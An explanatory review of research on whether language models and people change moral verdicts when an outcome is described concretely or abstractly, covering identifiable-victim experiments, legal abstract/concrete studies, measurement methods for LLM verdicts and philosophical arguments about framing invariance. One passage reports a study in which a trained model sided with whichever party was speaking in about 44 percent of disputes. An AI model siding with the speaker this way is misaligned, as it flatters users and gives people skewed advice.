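# Testing language models for shifts in moral verdicts between concrete and abstract descriptions

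## What changes when an outcome is described concretely or abstractly

People increasingly ask large language models for moral advice, and researchers have begun to test whether the advice depends on how someone describes the case. Some of this work compares concrete and abstract descriptions. A concrete description presents an outcome through particular people, events and details, while an abstract one presents it as a number, a rate, a category or a general rule. The researcher gives a model both descriptions and compares its verdicts. A verdict is the model's answer to a moral question, and it can be a choice, a rating or an allocation.

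Suppose a district council is deciding whether to close a clinic that serves 20,000 people and spend the money on other services. If the clinic closes, twelve current patients who would otherwise have lived will die within the year. The council asks a model for advice. One official writes in the briefing that closure will lead to "twelve additional deaths". Another writes a few lines about each of the twelve: a retired bus driver whose nurse adjusts his heart medicine every month, a mother of two with severe asthma, and so on. Should the model give the same advice in both cases?

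The obvious reason for the verdict to stay the same is that the deaths and the savings are the same in both briefings. A change in verdict caused only by the description is a framing effect. But the second briefing also tells the reader that one patient has children and another is old, and some people would give weight to those facts. The first official could close the gap by adding a summary of the patients' ages and how many dependants they have. Philosophers still disagree about whether the verdict should stay the same after that.

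The clinic example has a well-known precedent. *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) opens with a contrast that the economist Thomas Schelling drew in 1968. When a six-year-old girl needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas, strangers mail in a flood of small donations. But when Massachusetts hospitals will deteriorate without a sales tax, causing a barely perceptible rise in preventable deaths, hardly anyone offers money.

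Language models now interpret such descriptions for the people who make decisions. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, mention ethics consultations, case triage and policy analysis, where an analyst's choice of words could, without anyone noticing, determine the recommendation that a committee sees. Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, similarly worries that in grant evaluation and humanitarian aid, a model might favour a well-told individual case over a disaster described in statistics. In the clinic case, a model could give a patients' group with a good writer different advice from what it gives the finance department.

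### Four features that tend to change together

The two briefings about the clinic differ in more than one way, as do the materials in most experiments. At least four features can vary, each independently of the others.

| Feature | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | "Twelve patients will die. Nobody can tell yet which twelve." | "Twelve patients will die. The clinic has a list of who they are." |
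| Number | "One patient will die." | "Twelve patients will die." |
| Vividness | "Twelve patients will die for lack of treatment." | "Twelve patients will die for lack of treatment, gasping for air while their families wait for an ambulance." |
| Rule or case | "A council may close a clinic even when patients will die as a result." | "This council may close this clinic, although twelve patients will die as a result." |

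The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more help to a specific, described victim than to victims described statistically. The effect of identification itself is hard to isolate, because almost anything that picks out a person also gives information about them. Even a name suggests a sex and a background. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) avoided this problem by identifying recipients only by a randomly drawn number. Students received $10 each, half of them then lost it, and those who had kept theirs could give some to a student who had not. Some givers drew the recipient's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. Those who drew it first gave more, which is a minimal version of the effect because they knew nothing about the recipient except the number.

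People respond to the share of a group that dies as well as to the number of deaths. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) gives the example of ten deaths, which cause great concern in a community of 200 but much less in a population of many millions. If one briefing mentioned the clinic's 20,000 users and the other mentioned only the country, a change in verdict might come from that difference. Both briefings therefore have to state the same population.

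Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, come close to varying vividness alone. They added emotional descriptions of suffering, such as "terrified screams", to existing moral dilemmas while keeping the available actions, the number of people and the core outcomes fixed. The separation is imperfect because the reader also learns that the victims are terrified, a harm the original text may not have conveyed.

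The contrast between a rule and a case comes from a separate literature, in which "concrete" has several meanings. Mandelbaum and Ripley (2012), in *Explaining the Abstract/Concrete Paradoxes in Moral Psychology*, point out that it can mean describing an action in more detail, asking about a particular person instead of people in general, or setting the story in our world instead of an imaginary one. Their leading example is an experiment by Nichols and Knobe, who described a universe in which earlier events fully determine everything that happens. Asked whether anyone there could be fully morally responsible, 86 percent of participants said no. Asked about one man in that universe who kills his wife and children to be with his secretary, 72 percent said that he was fully responsible. The second question differs from the first in two ways, because it asks about a particular case and also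 describes a horrifying act.

Experiments on models also often begin by changing several things at once. Raiyan's basic test, adapted from work on human donors, compares a description of Rokia, a desperately poor seven-year-old girl from Mali who faces starvation, with a paragraph about food shortages affecting more than three million children in Malawi and hunger and displacement among millions of people in Zambia, Angola and Ethiopia. The two texts differ in whether they identify a victim, how many people they describe and how vivid they are. If a model gives more to Rokia, we can't tell from that result alone which difference was responsible, so Raiyan ran further experiments to separate their effects.

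Jenni and Loewenstein add three differences between identified and statistical victims. An identified victim will usually die for certain without help, whereas a statistical death is only probable. People usually judge the identified case after the accident or diagnosis, and the statistical one before it. An identified victim is also a reference group of one, all of which will die without help. In their experiments on people, this last factor, the proportion of those at risk whom help can save, mattered most. The clinic case therefore specifies twelve present patients who will certainly die, because a forecast of twelve deaths somewhere in the district would describe a different situation from the deaths of twelve named people.

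### How a model arrives at a verdict

A model's training has two broad stages. Anthropic's post on the *persona selection model* (2026) describes the first, pretraining, as learning from vast amounts of data to predict what comes next in a text. The data include news reports, charity appeals and philosophy papers, which write about death in different ways. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a model thereby learns to simulate many characters, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the assistant. Much of that later training is instruction tuning, which teaches the model to follow requests and give answers that people rate well. A model with only pretraining is called a base model. Comparing base models with instruction-tuned ones can hint at where a tendency comes from, but base models are awkward to test. In Raiyan's experiments, the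 smallest one often failed to answer in the required format.

Many models can also write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, either because their developers trained them to or because the user asks. The wording of the request matters because it can direct attention to one side of the contrast under test. Raiyan, for example, compared a request to think about how the victims feel with a request to think about lives saved per dollar. Sauter and Schirmer switched built-in reasoning off to compare models on equal terms, and found only marginal differences when they switched it back on.

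A model's verdict can also change by chance. At each step the model assigns probabilities to possible continuations, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely options; at zero it nearly always picks the most likely one. Suppose a model has a 70 percent chance of answering "keep the clinic open" whichever briefing it reads. Someone who asks once about each briefing will get two different answers 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), even though the description makes no difference. Setting the temperature to zero removes this noise, but it also makes a shift from 51 to 49 percent look like a complete reversal and hides a fall from 95 to 55 percent.

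Models can give different answers to the same question, so researchers ask it many times. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) put unchanged dilemmas to four models three times and found self-disagreement of 4 to 13 percent. Elkins and Chun collected 30 answers for each wording of each dilemma. Sauter and Schirmer collected 60 per scenario, using three phrasings of the question, two orders of the options and ten repetitions, each in a fresh session so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

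The form of the question also shapes the verdict. A forced choice offers fixed options, such as "close" and "keep open". A rating question asks, for instance, how wrong closure would be on a scale from 1 to 7. An allocation question asks the model to divide money; Raiyan's models could give away any whole-dollar amount from $0 to $5. Fixed options are easy to count, but they hide hesitation. When Elkins and Chun had people read a sample of the answers, they found that a plain agree-or-disagree count overstated real endorsement by 38 percent, because it had no place for a model that hedged or declined to judge. Free answers avoid this, but someone has to sort them into verdicts. van Nuenen and Sachdeva tried three protocols on the same material: verdict before explanation, explanation before verdict, and no instructions at all. A given model reached the same verdict on a given text under all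 three only 35.7 percent of the time, so a study that uses a single format can't separate the model's judgment from the effect of the format.

### The size of a shift

For ratings and allocations, most studies report the shift as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. Suppose that after each briefing, a model gives three ratings of how wrong it is to close the clinic. The ratings are 5, 6 and 7 after the personal accounts and 4, 5 and 6 after the bare number. The averages are 6 and 5 and both standard deviations are 1, so d is 1.

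When the two groups differ in size or spread, the formula weights them:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s, where s = √[((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)]

Here M stands for an average, n for the number of answers, and s₁ and s₂ for the two standard deviations. In Small and Loewenstein's lottery, the 39 students who had already drawn their recipient gave $3.42 on average, with a standard deviation of $2.51. The 37 who had not yet drawn gave $2.12, with a standard deviation of $1.79. The pooled standard deviation is about $2.19, so d is 1.30 / 2.19, or about 0.59, which means the averages differ by a little over half a standard deviation.

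People's answers rarely have a tiny spread, but a model may give nearly the same answer every time, and dividing by such a small spread produces a very large d. After one kind of reasoning prompt, Raiyan recorded a d of 6.37 for Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct, which had given the identified child the full $5 practically every time. The model's answer could have shifted by at most $5, and Raiyan attributes the figure to this ceiling. It therefore helps to read any d from a model alongside the averages in dollars or rating points. For forced choices, the usual measure is the flip rate, the share of matched pairs on which the preferred option changes. A matched pair is two descriptions of one outcome that differ only in the feature under test.

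### Three complaints behind the word "inconsistent"

A model can be inconsistent in the sense that it violates invariance, which requires the same verdict for every equivalent description of a case. Elkins and Chun tested a strict version by asking models to agree or disagree with proposals of the form "they should" and "they should not". A model contradicts itself if it agrees both that the council should close the clinic and that it should not, though it can coherently reject both proposals if closure is permissible but not required. Judged by whether they agreed or disagreed, four small models favoured the proposed action 24 percent of the time when the wording was positive and 77 percent when it was negative. Logic determines what counts as equivalent in that test, but people dispute whether "twelve deaths" and twelve life stories are equivalent descriptions.

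Another complaint is that a model's verdicts conflict with the principles it states. It agrees in general terms that a death counts the same however anyone describes it, but recommends closure after the first briefing and opposes it after the second. Raiyan found something similar. The models could correctly define the identifiable victim effect about 94 percent of the time, but placing a paragraph about research on the effect before the donation question did not change gifts to the identified child and reduced gifts to the statistical victims. This is not quite a contradiction, because the paragraph described how people behave without calling it a mistake, and a model can define a bias without endorsing a rule against it.

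The remaining complaint is that some verdicts stay the same when they should change. The case for closure is much weaker if it would cause 1,200 deaths instead of twelve. A model that gives the same rating in both cases lacks scope sensitivity, the capacity to respond to how many people are affected. When Raiyan described victims in full, one sick child received $3.60 on average and a group of eight received $3.59. These nearly equal donations don't necessarily show a lack of scope sensitivity, because $5 may buy the same amount of treatment in either case, and a donor who cares only about what the money achieves could then give equally to both.

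Reducing one of these faults can make another worse. A model that answers "keep it open" to every question about clinics has perfect invariance but no scope sensitivity. Training can produce a milder form of this imbalance. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained on moral arguments it had scored itself. Its verdicts became stable when the order of the material changed, but the share of its replies that accepted the user's framing rose from 5.2 to 7.5 percent. When both sides of a quarrel told their own story, the model still sided with whoever was speaking in 44.0 percent of cases, compared with 45.3 percent before training.

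## Experiments on people: identified victims, large numbers and general rules

A model that changes its advice between the two clinic briefings may only be responding as people do. Psychologists have compared people's reactions to such descriptions since the 1990s, and many experiments on models borrow their materials. The best-known experiments found large effects, but several later studies with more participants found small effects or none. Anyone who calls a model "as biased as people" therefore needs to specify the experiment and its participants.

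### Gifts to one child

Schelling observed the contrast between the sick girl and the underfunded hospitals in public life, and Small, Loewenstein and Slovic tested a similar contrast experimentally in *Sympathy and callousness*. Their experimenter approached 121 people sitting alone in a student centre in Pennsylvania, paid each of them $5 in one-dollar bills for a survey about technology, and then handed them a letter inviting them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters described Rokia, the girl whose story Raiyan later gave to models, and included her photograph. Others gave statistics about hunger in several African countries. People who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average, and those who read the statistics gave $1.17.

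Half of the participants first read a short lesson on how people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics, with the example of "Baby Jessica", who received over $700,000 from the public after she fell into a well in Texas. Participants who read the lesson gave almost equally to Rokia and to the statistical victims, but only because they gave Rokia less. Gifts to her averaged $1.36, while gifts to the statistical victims hardly changed, at $1.26.

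To test whether readers had taken the lesson as a hint that children like Rokia get too much, the researchers gave it to another 99 people. Half read that people react more strongly to specific victims, and half that people react less strongly to statistics. The wording made no detectable difference, and average gifts were between $1.00 and $1.43 in all four groups.

Two further experiments discouraged reliance on feeling without mentioning the effect. In one, with 159 people, Rokia received $2.38 when her story appeared alone and $1.43 when the statistics appeared beside it. In the other, 165 people began by either solving arithmetic problems or writing down what they felt on reading words such as "baby". Rokia then received $2.34 from those who had written about feelings and $1.19 from those who had calculated. The statistical victims received about $1.50 from both groups.

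The researchers argue that a particular child quickly arouses sympathy, which deliberate thought can suppress, but that thinking harder about a statistic doesn't create sympathy. Their measurements only partly support this. In the first experiment, people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics. But feelings correlated more strongly with donations among those who read about Rokia without the lesson (0.55, against 0.33 to 0.39 in the other groups).

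Small and Loewenstein's lottery, in which givers knew only a recipient's number, isolates the effect of identification much better than Rokia's letter does. They also tested the idea outside the laboratory by asking people to donate to Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses for families in need. They told some people that the charity had already selected the family and others that it would select one later. Nobody learned which family it was, but people gave more when the charity had already selected it.

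Kogut and Ritov (2005) held identification fixed and varied the number of victims. They asked people to contribute to life-saving treatment for either one sick child or a group of eight. *Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014) reports that the sum needed was the same in both versions. People gave far more to the single children than to the group, and felt more distress about them, even though some of these children were also in the group. The preference depended on seeing one appeal at a time. When Kogut and Ritov let people give to the child, the group or both, the two received similar amounts, and the average donation was lower than when people saw only one appeal.

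### More lives, less concern for each

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997) found that people placed less value on saving a life as the surrounding tragedy grew. This is psychophysical numbing, in which people care less about each additional life as the number of lives at stake increases. Västfjäll and colleagues illustrate it with a woman whom a donation could save. People are likely to give more if she is the only person in danger than if 87 others are in danger too, even though the donation would help her equally in both cases.

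A curve that rises and gradually flattens can describe this pattern. Suppose, purely for illustration, that concern equals the square root of the number of deaths:

v(n) = √n

If concern grows as the square root of the number of deaths, one death produces a concern of 1 and eight deaths produce about 2.8. Reducing 88 deaths to 87 lowers concern by √88 − √87, or about 0.05, so saving that person counts roughly a nineteenth as much as saving someone who is alone in danger.

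A simpler explanation is the proportion of lives saved, which mattered most in Jenni and Loewenstein's experiments. Small (2010) reviews further evidence that people give more weight to this proportion than to the number of lives. Many experiments change the number at risk and the proportion saved at the same time, so their results fit either explanation.

Neither explains why people would give less in total to eight children than to one. On the square-root curve, eight children matter more than one, but less than eight times as much. Västfjäll and colleagues argue that concern can fall as numbers rise, a pattern they call compassion fade, and that the fall can begin with the second victim. They showed each of 208 Swedish students Rokia, a boy named Moussa, or both children together, and asked how much of 70 kronor they would hypothetically give. On average, the students offered 37.7 kronor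 to a single child and 26.3 in total to the pair.

The gap was much smaller when the money was real. Another 168 students, who had just earned 70 kronor for a survey, gave 24.5 kronor to a single child and 21.5 to the pair. The difference is statistically significant at the 5 percent level only on a one-sided test, which looks only for an effect in the predicted direction. A two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.10. So this experiment is fairly weak evidence that people give less real money when there is a second child.

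The students also felt better about giving to one child than to two, and this statistically accounted for the difference in gifts. In the hypothetical version, they thought a gift to one child was more likely to make a real difference, but that belief did not account for the gap. In a later experiment, the decline reversed when the researchers described several children as a single unit. A tester who lists eight separate patients may therefore get a different result from one who describes a family of eight.

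Ye, Heldmann and colleagues (2020), in *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers*, played 20 short news stories to 21 people in a brain scanner. Part of the medial prefrontal cortex, a region people use to take another person's perspective, was more active during stories about one person than during stories about many, whether the events were terrible or dull. Activity in the right anterior insula, a region linked with sharing others' emotions, varied with how upsetting a story was but not with the number of people in it. The researchers conclude that people struggle to take the perspective of a crowd, which is a different explanation from a loss of warm feeling. But the participants only listened, so the experiment didn't test whether this brain activity affects behaviour.

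### Repetitions with small effects or none

Lee and Feeley (2016) pooled the published experiments on identified victims in a meta-analysis and found an average d of about 0.10 for a single identified victim. The original $1.66 gap in donations between Rokia and the statistics corresponds to a d of roughly 0.85. Maier and colleagues (2023) preregistered a repeat of the Rokia experiment, publicly fixing their method and analysis before collecting data, and found no effect.

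The original materials may have exaggerated the contrast. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, point out that Rokia's letter, unlike the statistics, had a photograph and explained how the money would help. It also told a story instead of giving a list, and it concerned only a child, while the statistics included adults. Hart and colleagues therefore wrote more closely matched appeals for single mothers in poverty. In their first experiment, 924 Americans read about one woman, five women, millions of women, or one woman together with the millions, and said how much they would donate if they won $50 in a draw. In the second, 1,085 people read about one woman or about many, with a photograph, a map or no picture. Neither experiment found a significant difference between one victim and many.

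*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) reports five studies with 7,996 people. In one, 984 Americans read a request for Christmas presents for 20 children from poor families. Those who saw a photograph of one of the children offered $64.20 on average, and those who saw no photograph offered $72.64, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers then added a name, an age and a few lines about the girl's home life. People asked to rate their feelings reported stronger feelings after reading this version, but a separate group of donors did not offer more. In a study about childhood cancer, a personal letter from parents aroused stronger feelings than a plain account of a hospital's work but led to smaller donations.

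These results count against the simplest emotional explanation, because a description can evidently move people without making them more generous. They don't refute every version of the effect, since all the donations in these five studies were hypothetical and the appeals about presents always asked for money for a whole group. Unlike Rokia, the photographed girl was never the only recipient. But hypothetical money probably doesn't fully explain the null results, because the Swedish students showed a larger gap with hypothetical money than with real money.

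The order of questions affected people's offers more than the photograph did. When Moche and colleagues asked people how much they would give to one child and then how much they would give to all 20, the average offer for the group was $89.92. People who had the same facts about the children but were asked only about the group offered an average of $47.09.

Some experiments that measured support for policies, rather than donations, found the opposite effect. Hart and colleagues describe work by Iyengar in which participants supported welfare programmes more after seeing statistics about poverty than after seeing a story about one poor person. A story about one person can lead people to think that the person is to blame. An earlier study by Hart found more support for climate policy after a story about many threatened polar bears than after a story about one. In their own experiment on single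 mothers, however, Hart and colleagues found no such difference in policy support. The clinic briefings ask for a policy recommendation, so the donation experiments may not predict even the direction in which people's advice would shift.

### A general rule and a particular culprit

In the abstract/concrete paradox, people reject a judgment as a general rule but accept it in a particular case, or the reverse. Most of the early experiments are about blame. In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, Nichols and Knobe (2007) described two universes to students in Utah. Earlier events determine everything in Universe A, and everything except human decisions in Universe B. Over 90 percent of the students thought our universe was more like B.

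Each student then answered one question about Universe A, either about people in general or about Bill, the man who kills his wife and children. Only 14 percent said that people in general could be fully responsible, while 72 percent held Bill fully responsible. The story about Bill was longer, so students might have forgotten which universe he lived in. Nichols and Knobe cut it to one sentence, in which Bill stabs his family, and 50 percent of a new group still said that he could be fully responsible. This was well above 14 percent, though the comparison involved only 41 students.

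The next experiment described a particular man in every version, to separate the effect of a particular case from the effect of a horrifying crime. Some students read that Bill stalks and rapes a stranger, and others that Mark cheats on his taxes. In Universe A, 64 percent thought the rapist could be fully responsible, but only 23 percent thought the tax cheat could. In Universe B, most students held both men responsible. The 23 percent for the tax cheat is close to the 14 percent for people in general. If the students in the two experiments are comparable, the horror of the crime explains most of the original difference, and the change from a rule to a case explains little of it.

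Nichols and Knobe consider several explanations. Strong emotion may stop people from applying a theory of responsibility that they hold. Emotion may instead be part of how people normally recognise responsibility, in which case their answer to the general question is less informative. A third possibility is that a mental process handles particular cases without emotion. They find emotional interference the most plausible explanation, but regard the question as unsettled. When they told 19 people about the conflict and asked which judgment to keep, ten kept the general rule and nine kept the verdict on Bill.

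Mandelbaum and Ripley doubt that emotion explains the pattern. They cite Cova and colleagues' study of patients with a form of dementia that severely blunts emotion. These patients answered the questions about Universe A as healthy people did. If strong feeling made people blame Bill, the gap between concrete and abstract verdicts should have been smaller for them.

Mandelbaum and Ripley propose instead that people unconsciously believe an agent is responsible whenever someone or something breaks a norm. Someone who reads the general question about Universe A concludes that nobody there is responsible, and nothing in the question conflicts with this conclusion. Someone who reads about Bill draws the same conclusion but also learns of a murder, and the unconscious belief implies that someone is responsible for it. Holding both beliefs is uncomfortable, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance,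 and the reader relieves the discomfort by giving up the weaker belief. Few people use a theory about determinism in daily life, but they look for culprits all the time, so readers give up the theory and blame Bill.

On this account, a long, vivid description of a woman buttering her bread should not make readers hold her more responsible, because she breaks no norm. A theory based on detail alone does not predict this. Results from Nahmias and colleagues fit the prediction reasonably well. In their study, which described another fully determined world, participants held a man who killed his wife more responsible than people there in general. They rated a man who gave a large sum to an orphanage only slightly more responsible than people in general, a difference that could be due to chance.

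The account is less useful outside questions of blame. It doesn't explain why people who already know that children are starving give more to one of them. Emotion explains more cases, because sympathy can increase gifts and anger can increase punishment. Small and Loewenstein found that players in a money game punished a selfish player more harshly if they had already drawn that player's number. Mandelbaum and Ripley can explain this too, but only if they also assume that thinking about a whole group of selfish players makes selfishness look less like a violation.

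### Judges in Brazil and Poland

In *Legal decision-making and the abstract/concrete paradox*, Struchiner, Almeida and Hannikainen (2020) found that both laypeople and professional judges sometimes reached opposite conclusions about a particular case and the general question it raised, even though judges have training and professional reasons to apply a rule consistently. The shift was largest among people who scored high on a measure of empathy. When participants considered both versions, their answers followed no single pattern, so the experiments don't establish that people would still endorse the difference after thinking about it.

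Struchiner and colleagues worked in Brazil, where judges have wide freedom to depart from the letter of a rule. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021), in *Do Formalist Judges Abide By Their Abstract Principles?*, repeated the work in Poland, where legal culture favours applying rules literally. To check this contrast, they asked 133 law graduates, most of them professors, how strictly judges in their own country follow the wording of the law. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant "as often as foreign judges", the average rating was 4.67 for Polish judges and 3.00 for Brazilian judges.

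The Polish experiment involved 72 judges, 183 law students and 86 other students. Each person read four legal disputes at one of three levels of detail. In one dispute, the state pays only for medicines on an official list unless the health minister agrees to an exception. In the abstract version, the question is whether courts should overturn the minister's refusal when patients need an unlisted medicine. The intermediate version describes a particular woman who needs one, and the most concrete version adds her name, age, town and illness.

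Across all four disputes, support for the less rule-bound outcome rose from 36 percent in the abstract version to 44 percent in the intermediate one and 48 percent in the most concrete one. Legal training did not reduce the shift. The data were about 193 times more probable if training made no difference than if it did. The shift was similar in the two countries, although the evidence for this is much weaker among legal professionals alone.

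The averages conceal large differences between the disputes.

| Dispute | Abstract | Particular person, no name | Particular person, named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban that protects a man's dignity against his own wishes | 20% | 61% | 53% |
| Foreign school diploma without the required stamp | 39% | 39% | 49% |
| Height requirement for the police | 28% | 29% | 39% |
| Medicine missing from the official list | 60% | 50% | 51% |

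The figures show support for the ban in the first row and for overturning the official decision in the others. In the dignity dispute, support rose by 41 points when the question concerned a particular, unnamed man. In the diploma and height requirement disputes, support rose by about ten points, and almost all of the rise came when names were added. In the medicine dispute, which is closest to the clinic example, support was lower for a particular patient than for patients in general. With only four disputes, the overall average depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose.

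The results for the 72 judges alone are also less certain than the main result. Their verdicts differed significantly between the abstract and intermediate versions, but not between the abstract and most concrete versions. Empathy also had a different effect than in Brazil. More empathic Polish participants favoured the less rule-bound outcome slightly more at every level of detail, so empathy doesn't explain why the level of detail changed verdicts.

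### Psychological distance

A broader explanation is construal level theory, according to which people think more abstractly about things that are distant in time or space, socially remote or unlikely. On this theory, someone asked about deaths next year in another country would think about general purposes and principles, while someone asked about deaths here tomorrow would think about details.

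*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) tested the theory's central claim in 78 laboratories with 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions. For each everyday action, participants chose between a description of its purpose and a description of its steps. Locking a door, for instance, could be described as "securing the house" or "putting a key in the lock". If the theory is right, greater distance should lead people to choose the purpose more often.

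Distance in time had an effect of d = 0.08, compared with 0.92 in the original study. Distance in space had an effect of 0.04, compared with 0.55, and unlikelihood had an effect of 0.03. Social distance appeared to make people think less abstractly (d = −0.27), but this effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for differences in how pleasant the descriptions were. A 2015 meta-analysis had found a medium-sized effect across earlier studies, but when other researchers corrected it for publication bias, the estimate for the link between distance and abstract thinking fell close to zero.

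Supporters of the theory dispute the result in a commentary, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They object that many participants were inattentive or were not native speakers, that some translations changed the meaning of the materials, and that some of the distances were weak or confusing. They also report a new study in which distance in time did affect abstract thinking. Even if they are right, the effect is too fragile to use as a tool in other experiments. To test how a model responds to an abstract description, it is safer to write one than to move the same story to a distant country and assume that this has the same effect. Calderon and colleagues measured how people describe actions, not their moral verdicts, so their result does not show whether a concrete description of a death changes what people decide.

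### A human baseline for models

The 2007 experiment with Rokia is a poor baseline by itself, although its materials are the ones used to test models. Donations in it had a standard deviation of about $2, so Lee and Feeley's average effect of 0.10 standard deviations amounts to about 20 cents out of $5. A model that gives Rokia 50 cents more than the statistical victims shifts less than the Pennsylvania students did but more than people do on average across the published studies. A model with no shift resembles the participants in several of the largest recent experiments.

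It is also safer to compare the gaps in dollars than in d, because one model's repeated answers often vary far less than different people's answers. A 50-cent gap could therefore give a d of 0.25 for people and 2 for the model.

The people and the model also need to do the same task. A model that reads one description in a fresh session should be compared with people who saw only one description, because people who see one child and a group side by side often treat them alike or favour the group. A model has no money to lose, so its closest human counterpart is someone making a hypothetical gift. For rules and cases, each dispute needs its own comparison, because Polish participants moved up 33 points on dignity and down 9 on medicine between the abstract and most concrete versions.

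No existing experiment provides the human figure for the clinic case. A researcher would have to recruit people, show each person one of the two briefings and ask for the same recommendation the model has to give.

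## Philosophical arguments: whether the verdict ought to stay the same

A model could match that human figure exactly and still give the council bad advice, because people may be wrong to change their verdicts. Whether they are wrong depends on what makes two descriptions equivalent, whether every moral question has a single right answer, and whether the facts have changed along with the words.

### The argument for invariance

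The standard example is a question about a disease that will probably kill 600 people. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave students two versions of it. The first group of 152 chose between Program A, which would save 200 people, and Program B, which had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent chose A. The second group of 155 chose between Program C, under which 400 people would die, and Program D, which had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent chose C.

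If 200 of the 600 live, the other 400 die, so C looks like A in other words, and D looks like B. All four programmes save 200 people on average, since a third of 600 is 200. Yet most of the first group preferred the certain result and most of the second preferred the gamble. In moral terms, the case for calling this a mistake is:

1. The two descriptions pick out the same options, with the same possible outcomes and the same probabilities.
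2. Moral value belongs to acts and outcomes, and the words that describe them add none.
3. So whatever verdict is right under one description is right under the other.
4. Only one verdict is right.
5. So anyone whose verdict changes with the description is wrong at least once.

*Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) examines the assumptions behind expected utility theory, in which a rational person weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and chooses the option with the highest total. Theorists had given up some of these assumptions in the face of counterexamples, but all of them accepted invariance, the principle that preferences should not depend on how the options are described. Invariance covers preferences of every kind, and it applies to any two descriptions that the person choosing would, on reflection, regard as describing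 the same problem. The clinic briefings meet that condition only if the council, on reflection, agrees that the life stories add nothing relevant.

Tversky and Kahneman compare a change of description with a change of viewpoint in the mountains. If one peak looks taller from the valley and another looks taller from the pass, a traveller can know that at least one impression is wrong without knowing which. A surveyor could find out by measuring the peaks, but nobody can measure which verdict is right. Tversky and Kahneman admit that it isn't obvious which preference to abandon in the disease problem.

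One way to secure invariance would be to put every problem into a standard format before judging it, but this wouldn't show which verdict is right. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's examples, 90 of 100 lung cancer patients who have surgery survive the operation, and 34 are alive after five years. Of 100 who have radiation, all survive the treatment and 22 are alive after five years. Eighteen percent of people who read these survival figures preferred radiation, compared with 44 percent of those who read the corresponding numbers of deaths. Hospitals could make the wording uniform by giving only survival figures or only deaths, but many more patients would choose radiation if they gave only deaths. A council that insisted on bare numbers in every briefing would likewise become more consistent without learning whether its decisions were right.

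### What a choice of words tells the listener

Step 1 depends on what "the same" means. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue that two descriptions must be both logically equivalent, meaning that each is true whenever the other is, and information equivalent, meaning that a listener can't infer anything relevant from the speaker's choice between them.

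The encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* gives an example in which managers tend to describe impressive research teams by their success rate and poor ones by their failure rate, even when the teams' records are identical. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all teams are good, and that managers mention successes for 80 percent of the good teams and 40 percent of the weak ones, and failures otherwise. Someone who hears about successes should put the chance that the team is good at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or two-thirds, while someone who hears about failures should put it at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or a quarter. It would therefore be unreasonable to fund both teams equally.

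Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss the same explanation for why people prefer beef labelled "75% lean" to beef labelled "25% fat". The first label suggests that beef is usually less lean. Levy (2022), in *Framing provides reasons*, treats a frame as implicit testimony. A doctor who talks about survival may be recommending the operation without saying so, and a patient can reasonably give that weight.

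This defence works only where the speaker's choice of words depends on something relevant. In the clinic case, an official who usually writes in bare numbers may have added twelve life stories because the deaths seemed to outweigh the savings. If the official knows the district well, the council has some reason to listen. It has much less reason if the patients' group wrote the stories, because the group would have written them whatever the budget. In an experiment where a coin toss decides which briefing the reader sees, the wording carries no information. A reader who doesn't know about the coin may still draw a sensible but wrong inference. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) compares such cases to visual illusions, in which cues that help people judge depth in the real world mislead them on paper.

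Sher and McKenzie are also more cautious about the disease problem than about beef and research teams. *Framing Effects* leaves open whether leaked information can justify people's choices there. A different objection is that Programs A and C may not be logically equivalent as people read them. Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, complains that the debate gives this possibility too little attention. "200 people will be saved" can mean "at least 200", as "I have $10" often means "at least $10". On that reading, Program A saves between 200 and 600 people. Program C, read as "at least 400 people will die", saves between zero and 200. Someone who prefers A to the gamble and the gamble to C then has consistent preferences. The clinic briefings need to be checked for the same problem, because readers could take "twelve additional deaths" as a minimum but twelve life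 stories as a complete list.

Step 2 is harder to reject. Words can matter morally when they have effects of their own, and Tversky and Kahneman point out that a description can change how people experience what happens to them. For example, a patient who finds her expected death listed under "efficiency savings" is insulted. But that insult is itself an outcome, so the two options differ in fact as well as in wording.

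In *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, Żuradzki (2022) looks for moral reasons that might justify the usual answers to the disease problem. One is the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. When the options are described in terms of people saved, the starting point is 600 deaths, so Program A rescues 200 people and merely allows the rest to die. When they are described in terms of people dying, the starting point is 600 living people, so choosing Program C can look like killing 400 of them. The other reason is fairness, because everybody shares the same fate under the gamble.

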